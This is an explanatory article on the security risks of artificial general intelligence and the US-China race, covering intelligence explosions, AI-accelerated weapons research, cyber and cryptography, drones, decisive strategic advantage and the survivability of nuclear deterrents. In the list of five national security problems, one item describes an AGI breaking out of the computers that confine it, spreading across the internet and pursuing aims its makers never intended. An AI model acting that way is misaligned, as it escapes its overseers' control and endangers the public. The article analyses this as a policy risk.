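# Military and international security risks of artificial general intelligence, and the race between states to build it

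## What artificial general intelligence is and why states see it as a security matter

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs most intellectual tasks at least as well as capable humans and has some autonomy in working out how to reach a goal a person gives it. Governments treat AGI as a national security matter because intellectual work goes into nearly everything that makes a state strong, from designing weapons and breaking codes to running an economy. If one state's machines did that work much better or more cheaply than a rival's people, that state could quickly pull ahead. The rival can foresee this, and much of the danger lies in how it might respond. The United States and China matter most because they have the strongest AI industries and both hold nuclear weapons.

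### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Definitions of AGI differ in how demanding they are. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025), a vice president of the research organisation RAND, defined it as human-level or better intelligence across "a wide variety of cognitive tasks". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires AGI to do most cognitive tasks as well as the most competent humans. A system that drafts contracts about as well as an ordinary solicitor, and does a hundred other tasks at a similar level, arguably meets Mitre's definition but not this one. The Aspen Strategy Group's *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* also requires human-level autonomy, which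 would exclude a brilliant system that needed constant supervision.

People can therefore agree on every fact about today's models and still disagree about whether AGI exists. Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence, a position that Rendall and colleagues ascribe to "a few". The US government has also used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general since September 2026, so an American statement about it may concern software that is already on sale. Researchers at RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* try to avoid the dispute over definitions by asking what effects particular capabilities would have. That seems right for questions of security, because a defence ministry needs to know whether a rival's system can break into its networks, whether or not the system counts as AGI.

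Superintelligence (ASI), in the stricter sense researchers use, means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far above us as we are above frogs or fieldmice. They say it remains a theoretical possibility for now.

AGI might quickly become superintelligence through an intelligence explosion. AI research is intellectual work, so an AI system that is good at it can help build a better one, which then does the research better still. The number of systems doing the research also matters. The Aspen Strategy Group paper points out that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and that the developer can afterwards run many copies at once, equivalent to hundreds of thousands of research workers. The feedback could work through better software, better chip designs or the manufacture of more chips.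 Software would presumably improve fastest, because it needs no new factories.

AI progress becomes explosive only if each improvement takes sufficiently less time than the one before. Suppose AI systems double in ability over twelve months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the previous one. The doublings then take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, which never add up to more than 24 months, so in theory ability grows without limit within two years. Real systems would hit some ceiling first. If every doubling takes twelve months, growth is exponential, and if each takes longer than the last because the easy discoveries run out, progress slows. Sceptics such as the political scientist James Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre add that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they have any effect outside a computer.

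### What AI could do by December 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that a model completes in half its attempts. In March 2025 the best models managed about an hour. In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks to the test and found a doubling time of about 3.6 months (roughly 110 days), so the pace has quickened somewhat. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report in The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

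A computer can check the answers to those tasks, which makes the models look more capable than they would on other work. Developers train them heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this method is hard to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. METR also asked models to design AI evaluations for its own staff. According to Faisal, the staff found none of the designs good enough to use, although the best model reached "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had fallen clearly below it.

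Data from inside the companies support this. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents (AI systems that carry out many steps on their own) finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, yet fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such internal figures to estimate the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time: about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart at the same success rate are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Everyday research is evidently much messier than a test, and the figure of "about a working week" does not mean that AI can replace an employee for a week.

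Nobody has a clean measure of how much AI research AI now does. OpenAI's *the work now within reach* counted 3.1 agent-workdays in its research organisation for every human workday in mid-August 2026. But *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that this figure measures how long agents run, not what they achieve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge the results.

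The best evidence on results comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's findings that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace and that, tentatively, AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when the team includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

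So the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion has started in at least one leading company. Informed people disagree sharply about whether it will compound. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, while Naam's figures suggest that the forecasters' charts far overstate AI's progress in real work.

### Five ideas from international relations

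No higher authority protects states, so each tracks how its military and economic strength compares with that of others. The distribution of that strength among states is called the *balance of power*. Scholars since Thucydides have seen uneven growth as a cause of war, because it makes a declining state fear what a rising one will do later.

A *security dilemma* arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Suppose Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to China to keep a margin of safety. Beijing sees a rival trying to hold it down and invests heavily in its own chip factories. Washington takes the factories as proof that Beijing wants to overtake it, and tightens the restrictions. This can happen even if neither government wants a war, as long as each is unsure of the other's intentions. If the responses become a sustained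 competition to build up military strength, the result is an *arms race*.

AI makes the uncertainty worse. A data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a model for hospitals or for cyberattacks. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues stress. Tests of what it can do are imprecise. After weeks of access inside Anthropic, METR's team still gave a range from barely any acceleration to almost threefold. A foreign intelligence service would usually have much less information.

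*Deterrence* means persuading an opponent that acting would do it more harm than good, usually by threatening retaliation. Between nuclear powers, it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy's first strike. A *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones, would undermine deterrence. Some writers think superintelligence could provide such an advantage, while others think that countermeasures would weaken it or that spies would soon pass the secret to other countries. States may act out of fear of such an advantage even if it is unattainable.

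### Five problems for national security

Mitre put a question to the senators. What would the US government do if a company announced that its next model could produce, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1% of humans? With a RAND colleague, Joel Predd, he had sorted the possible consequences of AGI into five problems:

1. Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give one state a capability that decides a conflict. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike", which exploits so many weaknesses in an enemy's defences that the enemy cannot hit back by the same means.
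2. Systemic shifts. AGI might change what makes armies and economies strong without producing any single decisive weapon. It could, for instance, tilt the contest between hiders and finders, such as submarines and the forces that hunt them.
3. Empowered non-experts. AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that takes an amateur through the steps of making a dangerous weapon, such as a virulent piece of malware or a weapon of mass destruction. Knowing how to build a weapon is not the same as building it, as Mitre concedes, but AI agents may help with some of the practical tasks too.
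4. Artificial entities. AGI might become an actor in its own right. A system with advanced programming skills could break out of the computers that confine it, spread across the internet and pursue aims that its makers never intended.
5. Instability. The pursuit of AGI might itself bring on a conflict. A government that overestimates a rival's progress could strike early or begin a military build-up, the sort of miscalculation that people feared during the Cold War.

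The framework does not cover how likely each problem is, and Mitre called the arrival of AGI only "plausible". It is useful because it shows that the problems call for conflicting policies. Wonder weapons are an argument for speed, because the advantage would go to whoever gets them first. In a systemic shift, those who put the technology to use would benefit most. Mitre draws here on the political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose history of military innovation suggests that adopting a new technology matters more than inventing it. A government that takes this view would worry less about a rival being a few months ahead and more about its own procurement rules. Empowered non-experts and artificial entities threaten both the United States and China, and hurrying makes both problems harder to manage. Instability could arise even if AGI is impossible, because perceptions of its feasibility,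 Mitre said, "could become as critical as the technology itself".

### The actors, and the comparison with nuclear weapons

The US and Chinese governments can fund AI, regulate it and buy it for their armed forces, and Washington also controls which advanced chips American firms may sell abroad. President Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", though how far either government behaves as if it were in a race is a separate question. A few companies build the systems, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. All of them depend on compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI. A large share of the world's advanced chips is made in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, so the AI industry's main source of chips is also the place where a war between the two powers already seemed most likely to start. Other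 states play smaller roles. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a survey that Rendall and colleagues cite counted 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries as early as 2020.

Officials and scholars often compare artificial general intelligence with nuclear weapons. The two are similar in some respects, though their differences matter at least as much. Both raise the fear that a rival will build the technology first, and both depend on scarce physical inputs: enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb, and advanced chips for a leading AI model.

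Private firms build the most advanced AI, whereas governments built and owned the atomic bomb and decided what to do with it. Mitre listed this among the difficulties for the US government, whose officials may not know what the technology can do. A government that wants to slow the technology down, keep it secret or share it with a rival must first deal with companies that have their own investors and customers.

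AGI also differs from nuclear weapons in having civilian uses. A warhead has no commercial value, but the same AI model can write software for a bank and look for flaws in an enemy's networks. A state that holds back on AI therefore gives up money and economic growth as well as military strength, and a rival's large investment in AI may have nothing to do with war.

AI is also much easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and whoever copies the weights has the model. Someone who steals a bomb's blueprint must still obtain the fissile material, while someone who steals the weights needs only enough chips to run them. Running hundreds of thousands of copies, as an intelligence explosion would require, still takes data centres on a scale that few states possess. Copying also complicates arms control. Nuclear treaties became possible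 once the parties had ways to check compliance, and the Aspen Strategy Group paper found no comparably reliable method for AI. It proposes starting with the hardware, because software is hard to inspect and the supply of advanced chips passes through a few bottlenecks.

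## How AGI could become military and economic power

An AI system, however capable, has no military effect until a state turns its output into something an army, a spy agency or a treasury can use. This could take hours for some uses and decades for others. The difference matters because the state that leads in AI may be only a few months ahead.

### Faster weapons research

In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon under President Biden, compared AGI to 10,000 Einsteins who never get tired. Such a system might find materials that hide aircraft from radar, batteries that make laser weapons practical, or new ways to track submarines. A rival would struggle to prepare because it is hard to predict which of these would come first.

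*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives an example of how disruptive AI-accelerated research could be. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace. The US Navy plans to buy twelve Columbia-class submarines. Before the last of them first went on patrol, undersea sensing would be fifty years ahead of where planners had expected it to be when that submarine retired.

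For this to happen, AI has to speed up the slowest step in research, which is often making and testing things, such as stressing a new alloy until it breaks or flying a missile. Opinions on the likely speed-up differ enormously. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI might even slow science down, if good predictions from a wrong theory keep researchers attached to it. Pruet and colleagues quote both and think the case for acceleration is getting stronger, but concede that there are very few measurements. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half the experts gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The respondents were experts on AI, and not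 necessarily on alloys or missiles.

AI might also make weapons cheaper. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware tenfold. The state leading in AI could then quickly build weapons that a weaker rival could not afford to counter. Better research alone would not achieve this, because much of the price of a warship comes from building it. Shipyards would have to change too.

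### Cyber attack and defence

Software doesn't have to be manufactured, so a model that is good at hacking could be useful as soon as it is trained. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on targets such as hospitals and water treatment plants, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Days later OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that it would at first give the strongest of these capabilities only to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Holding back part of a product costs a company sales, which makes the warning more credible, although AI companies also have some interest in advertising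 the power of their products.

Winning a war this way is much harder than shutting down a water plant. The attacker has to be inside the right military networks before the fighting starts, and has to keep the enemy's systems down long enough for its own forces to take advantage. Horowitz notes that the Stuxnet malware attack, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, was very hard to carry out, and thinks people overestimate how easily a "magic" cyber weapon could break into a well-defended network. Such operations are rare because they need scarce skilled labour, which AGI could supply. But AGI might not give the attacker a way into a network with no outside connection, or a chance to rehearse on equipment the attacker has never seen.

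Even a partial success could be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues note that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then expect to win, the rival because of its secret access and the state because it was unaware of the breach.

### Intelligence analysis and code-breaking

Intelligence agencies already use AI to search satellite images and to combine different kinds of data. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, told ChinaTalk that American headquarters have helped Ukraine merge Russian phone records, radio signals and satellite radar images into one picture, so that commanders can act faster than the enemy. AGI might combine everything an agency collects and also draw conclusions from it.

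Pruet and colleagues distinguish two kinds of secret that an AGI might uncover. "Social secrets" are facts about people, such as what a cabinet decided about its war plans, and an AI might infer them from patterns in behaviour even if nobody leaks them. "Technological secrets" are facts about the physical world or mathematics, which anyone capable enough can rediscover without spying. For example, GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret, but other people worked it out and published it years later. An AI in a single data centre might similarly work out the physics of a rival's weapons, and the rival would probably never notice.

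An AI can infer a secret only if the secret leaves traces in the data or follows from something the AI can work out. A randomly chosen password does neither. Leaders also have to trust the result enough to act on it, and a guess about a closed meeting is of little use to a president unless analysts can show how often such guesses are right. This is much less of a problem for code-breaking, because anyone can try a recovered key and see whether it works.

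### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve without the key. The weaknesses are in that mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

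The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

The US government had already referred to the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA, the US codemaking and codebreaking agency, and two other agencies judged in a joint statement that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). British officials confirmed a new discovery and also saw no immediate threat, according to a press report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum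 Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

A government that had made such a discovery alone, and kept quiet, might have held an advantage that no satellite could detect. If the weakness was serious enough, it could have read its rivals' messages without building a weapon. It could also have decrypted old messages, since the NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later. New encryption protects only messages sent after it is adopted, and adoption is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, while American and British authorities have set the start of 2031 as the general goal, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026).

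However, this advantage was not exclusive. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and both pointed out that American labs are not the only ones doing research. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described AI-discovered attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, but any capable rival could have read the paper and tried the same approach on other targets.

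Outsiders also cannot tell how powerful the December findings are. A mathematical weakness may let an attacker read messages in an afternoon, or it may only turn an impossible calculation into one that takes an enormous amount of computing power. The case shows that AI can produce militarily relevant knowledge suddenly and out of sight, but it does not yet show that such knowledge can decide a conflict.

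### Autonomous weapons in large numbers

The war in Ukraine shows what narrow AI can do. Ukrainian operators told Joshi that elite pilots who steer a drone by video hit the target up to 70–75% of the time, but average ones perhaps 15–20%, partly because jamming cuts the signal. Software that takes over for the last few hundred metres, and in some cases the last two kilometres, raises the rate above 80% after about half an hour of training. An average pilot therefore needs little more than one drone per hit instead of five to seven. These numbers come from operators and the firms that build the systems, so they may overstate the benefit, but the improvement would be large even if the true rate with the software were 50%.

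Horowitz calls the result "precise mass", meaning that almost everyone can now afford accurate weapons in large numbers. This doesn't require AGI, but AGI might help forces adapt faster, for example by rewriting guidance software overnight when the enemy changes its jamming. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, predicts that a force able to learn overnight would crush one tied to a procurement cycle of several years.

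Drones need motors, batteries and explosives, and SCSP treats the industry that produces them as a true measure of a country's strategic depth. A state with the best AI and few factories could design excellent drones but not build many. It is also unclear whether the drones would fight as coordinated swarms. Horowitz notes that an enemy can jam or hack the signals drones send each other, so it may be better for them not to communicate. Underwater drones would also struggle to coordinate by radio, which hardly travels through water.

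Cheap drones also spread quickly, which makes them a poor basis for a lasting lead. Paul Scharre (2026) argues that the United States will not have the advantage in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and precision-guided weapons, and that smaller states and even non-state groups can now do more damage. He calls the recent conflict with Iran America's "first taste" of this.

### Economic growth that pays for forces

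Economic growth would take the longest to affect military power, but its effect could be the largest. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner considers growth of tens of percent a year plausible once robots can do physical work. If two economies start equal and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 3%, the first will be about ten times as large as the second after ten years. It could then spend about ten times as much on weapons with the same share of its income.

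Researchers at RAND call an early lead in AGI a "decisive economic advantage" if it lasts and reinforces itself. Businesses in the leading country use better AI to produce more, the country reinvests the proceeds in AI, and its lead grows. How quickly it grows depends partly on how much compute AGI needs. Pruet and colleagues cite a model by the research group Epoch AI in which AI doubles world productivity within three years if AGI requires a training run only 2,500 times larger than the largest so far.

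To turn a lead in AI into economic and military power, a state needs its firms to reorganise around the technology. It then needs robots and power stations, and its government has to tax the gains and spend them on its forces. The gains also have to stay mostly at home, which is doubtful if companies sell the same models abroad. Pruet and colleagues add that a state could invest too much in the wrong kind of AI and end up weaker than more careful rivals. They suggest measuring how long a government would take in a crisis to redirect the country's computing power to national purposes. A country with many commercial data centres might be slow to do this.

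AI could also strengthen a country by making it less dependent on foreign suppliers. Germany needed less natural saltpetre for explosives after it invented the Haber-Bosch process, and researchers now use AI to look for substitutes for rare earth elements. Finding one would barely affect economic growth, but it would weaken a rival's threat to cut off supplies.

### The argument for a decisive strategic advantage

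The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). His argument depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the transition takes days or weeks, the first project to begin it will probably finish before any other has started, because competitors are usually more than a few weeks apart. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time.

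Aschenbrenner applies this to war, expecting superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. The leading state would be able to cripple much of an enemy's forces by hacking, and would have robot armies and weapons nobody has thought of yet. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with weapons perhaps a generation better routed a large Iraqi army in a few weeks. If a technological lead of a few decades was enough for that, and AI produces a few decades of progress in two or three years, then a lead of two or three years could decide a war between great powers.

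The value of a lead depends on the pace of progress. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader's capability is 2^(lead ÷ doubling time) times the follower's. The table shows a six-month lead at three speeds of progress. The middle row uses METR's November 2026 estimate, and the bottom row is a hypothetical intelligence explosion. The last column shows what remains of the lead if the follower steals a two-month-old copy of the leader's model.

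| Capability doubles every | Ratio with a six-month lead | Ratio after the theft |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1 month | 64 | 4 |

These ratios compare the length of the tasks that AI models can finish, which is what METR measures, not military power. A ratio of 3.2 means that one model can finish tasks about three times as long as another can. A weapons programme also contains many steps that AI may not speed up. If a weapon takes four years to design and another eight to test, produce and bring into service, AI that makes the design work 3.2 times faster cuts the total from 12 years to about nine and a quarter. AI that makes the design work 64 times faster, which is twenty times the first speedup, cuts the total to just over eight years and delivers the weapon only 14 months sooner than the first system.

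The ratio can also understate an advantage. Pruet and colleagues describe military "traps", moves that look attractive but turn out badly only several decisions later. If the trouble appears at the eighth decision, a planner that looks nine decisions ahead can set the trap and one that looks seven ahead will fall into it, even though the two are nearly equal in ability.

Time is probably the biggest problem for the argument that AGI would give the leader a decisive advantage. If a state leads by six months, its rival will match its current system six months from now. In that time the leader could carry out a cyber attack or break an enemy's codes, but it could not build a new fleet. Any decisive advantage from a short lead would therefore have to come mostly from software, unless AGI also learned to build things much faster than people can.

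### The diffusion objection

In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, which offers a framework to explain how AGI could lead the United States or China to gain or lose geopolitical power and influence. The framework leaves open whether AGI would make either state stronger.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, bring lasting power to countries that spread them through the whole economy, more than to those that invent them or dominate the newest industries. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States rose faster, in Ding's account, because it had many more ordinary engineers who could put new machinery to work. A commentary in *PLA Daily translation reflections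 on warfare brought by AGI* describes China's 2025 "AI+" plan as mainly about adoption, with targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. On Ding's view, this focus looks less like a sign that China is behind. According to CFR's *The AI Balance of Power*, middle powers such as Japan and India also hope that using AI well will matter as much as inventing it.

Armed forces may be especially slow to adopt AI. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that a feast is no use to someone whose jaw is wired shut. Horowitz worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while bureaucracy and budgeting hold the government back, and that China might make them later but adopt them faster. A new weapon has to be procured and produced, as Scharre stresses, but soldiers also have to train with it, and commanders have to trust it before they change their plans. *The Path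 of Most Resistance*, a paper for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, therefore treats integration into military capabilities as a condition for AGI to cause strategic surprise.

A defender of Aschenbrenner could reply that AGI, unlike electricity, might help with its own adoption. It might write the training manuals, redesign the factories and run the robots in them, which would shorten the delays that Ding found. Frightened governments can also drop their usual procurement rules. The historical case seems weakest to me here, though robots and mines still take time to build, and new weapons still need testing.

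Theft shortens a lead further. In the table, stealing a two-month-old model reduces a 64-fold lead to a fourfold one. Followers may not need to steal, though. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, takes the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a follower can get within about three months of the leader by training its own model on the leader's outputs. But running a copied model still takes chips. CFR puts the American share of the world's AI computing clusters at about 75% in May 2025, against 15% for China, so with the same model the United States could have run about five times as many copies. A country that lost its software lead to theft would therefore still have its lead in computing power.

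Finally, military superiority does not always get a state what it wants. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, also for Perry World House, argues that even with "wonder weapons", a state would face important limits in turning force into political results. The United States defeated Iraq's army within weeks in 2003 and then spent years failing to pacify the country. The limits are tighter against a nuclear power. James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that even huge economic and conventional military advantages from AGI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed state.

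On balance, the sceptics have the stronger case when the lead is a few months. Their case is weaker if the leader is several years ahead and has most of the world's computing power, because it would then have time to build the factories and train the troops.

### Whether attack or defence gains more

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. When attacking is easy, states have more reason to strike first and to fear that others will.

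In cyberspace, attackers have traditionally had the advantage, because they need only one flaw while defenders have to close them all. AI could reverse this. A software company can run a strong model over its own code before releasing it and permanently fix the flaws it finds. This works best if defenders get the new model first, as OpenAI intended with its trusted testers, but it works badly for a hospital that takes years to update its computers. So attackers will probably gain at first, and defenders later if they fix flaws faster than new code adds them and better models uncover them.

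Cryptography may be a favourable case for defenders. In July 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that AI could not have become good at code-breaking at a better time, because the world was already replacing its older encryption and could test the new methods before relying on them (quoted in Willison, 2026). He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems on which encryption could be based. Defenders would then have no secure encryption to switch to.

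Sensors and cheap drones make it hard to move a large force without the enemy seeing and hitting it, which helps the defender. SCSP agrees that this visibility favours defence, but warns that it also raises the risk of pre-emption, because if each side can see the other's bases and depots, each may want to hit them before its own are hit. Scharre stresses that weaker adversaries can now reach American forces far behind the front. Armies might therefore be able to do more damage at a distance even as conquering territory becomes harder.

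Analysts disagree more about weapons that do not exist yet. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect attackers to gain, for instance from new biological weapons. Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat many of the feared breakthroughs. Aschenbrenner predicts both far more destructive weapons and impenetrable missile defences, which would each upset the balance in turn. If the advantage swung back and forth like this, whichever side was ahead would be tempted to use its lead before it disappeared.

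## Whether AGI could undo nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence would limit what a state that led in AI could force its rivals to do, unless AGI let it disarm them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment gave the example of the United States and Russia in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States cannot force Russia's leaders to give up anything they care about deeply, because they can respond by raising the risk of nuclear war.

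### Why the ability to retaliate matters

A nuclear first strike is suicidal if the victim can still hit back, so deterrence depends far more on how many weapons would survive an attack than on how many a state owns. The United States has missiles in underground silos and on submarines, as well as bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. The submarines and trucks are the hardest to hit because an enemy knows where the silos are.

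James Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. His chapter "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers still fight limited wars, as India and Pakistan did in 1999, but none has tried to conquer or disarm another.

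Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways to take away a rival's second strike. An attacker could destroy the weapons before they launch, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or shoot down the missiles in flight. It would probably need some combination of these.

### Finding the submarines

An attacker would have to locate every missile submarine at the same moment, precisely enough to hit it, and destroy them all within minutes. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could make the attack fail. The search area is tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it, but nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

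AI could help find submarines by combining weak clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation imagines a large fleet of radar satellites that spot the faint wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Others would use laser pulses to detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones would then follow them. But Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that small underwater vehicles have little power and struggle to communicate, which makes it hard for them to track a submarine in real time.

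Recent studies are mostly reassuring. Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Only AI that processes passive sonar, which listens without sending out a pulse, offered a real improvement, and it was incremental. The paper concludes that none of these technologies poses a meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are currently survivable. Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) adds that a state can use better sensors and underwater drones to protect its own submarines as well as to hunt others. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. This forecast is less reassuring if AI accelerates the science. In the OpenAI thought experiment, undersea sensing advances ten times as fast, so 20 years of progress would take two years.

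Making a submarine quieter cannot hide the antineutrinos its reactor gives off, particles that pass through seawater almost without interacting. In *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos*, Hallsjö (2026) calculated how well a 20,000-tonne underwater detector in the Strait of Gibraltar could detect them. If a submarine with a 100-megawatt reactor passed three kilometres away at 18 knots, the detector would register about 1.6 antineutrinos on average, plus about 0.1 false signals, during the six-hour passage. An alarm set to go off at two signals would catch the submarine about 51% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 0.6%.

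Wider waters are much harder to cover. The gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom would need about 133 such detectors, weighing 2.7 million tonnes in total, for similar performance, or about 80, weighing 1.6 million tonnes, for a clearly weaker result. A submarine could also slow down to make detection less likely. In Hallsjö's simplest model, halving its speed cuts the signal to a quarter and leaves roughly a one-in-eight chance of detection. An alarm would only reveal that a submarine had passed through, so the attacker would still have to follow it into the open ocean.

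Some countries' submarines are easier to find than others'. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. British and Chinese submarines also have to use known chokepoints. A breakthrough in detection might therefore expose one country's fleet long before it exposed all of them.

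### The odds of destroying every submarine

Suppose, for illustration, that a country has eight submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the attacker destroys all eight with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. In the remaining third of cases, at least one submarine survives to retaliate. At 99% per submarine, the attacker destroys all eight about 92% of the time, which still leaves about a one-in-thirteen chance of retaliation. To reduce that chance to one in a thousand, the attacker would need a miss rate of about one in 8,000 per submarine.

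The attempts would probably not be independent. Suppose that all eight depend on the same sensor network, which works perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise fails completely. The attacker's chance against each submarine is still 95%, but its chance of destroying all eight is now also 95%, rather than the 66% it would be if the attempts were independent. But when the network fails, all eight survive and the retaliation is much worse. Shared causes can also hurt the attacker, for example if the first explosion warns the other crews. With a 95% chance against each submarine, the chance of destroying all eight can be anywhere from 60% to 95%, depending on how the failures are related.

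### Finding the mobile launchers

Satellites can see a truck-mounted missile launcher much more easily than a submarine, and AI is good at picking out objects in large sets of images. The United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can examine. China shows its launchers in public parades, and pictures of them can be used to train the software.

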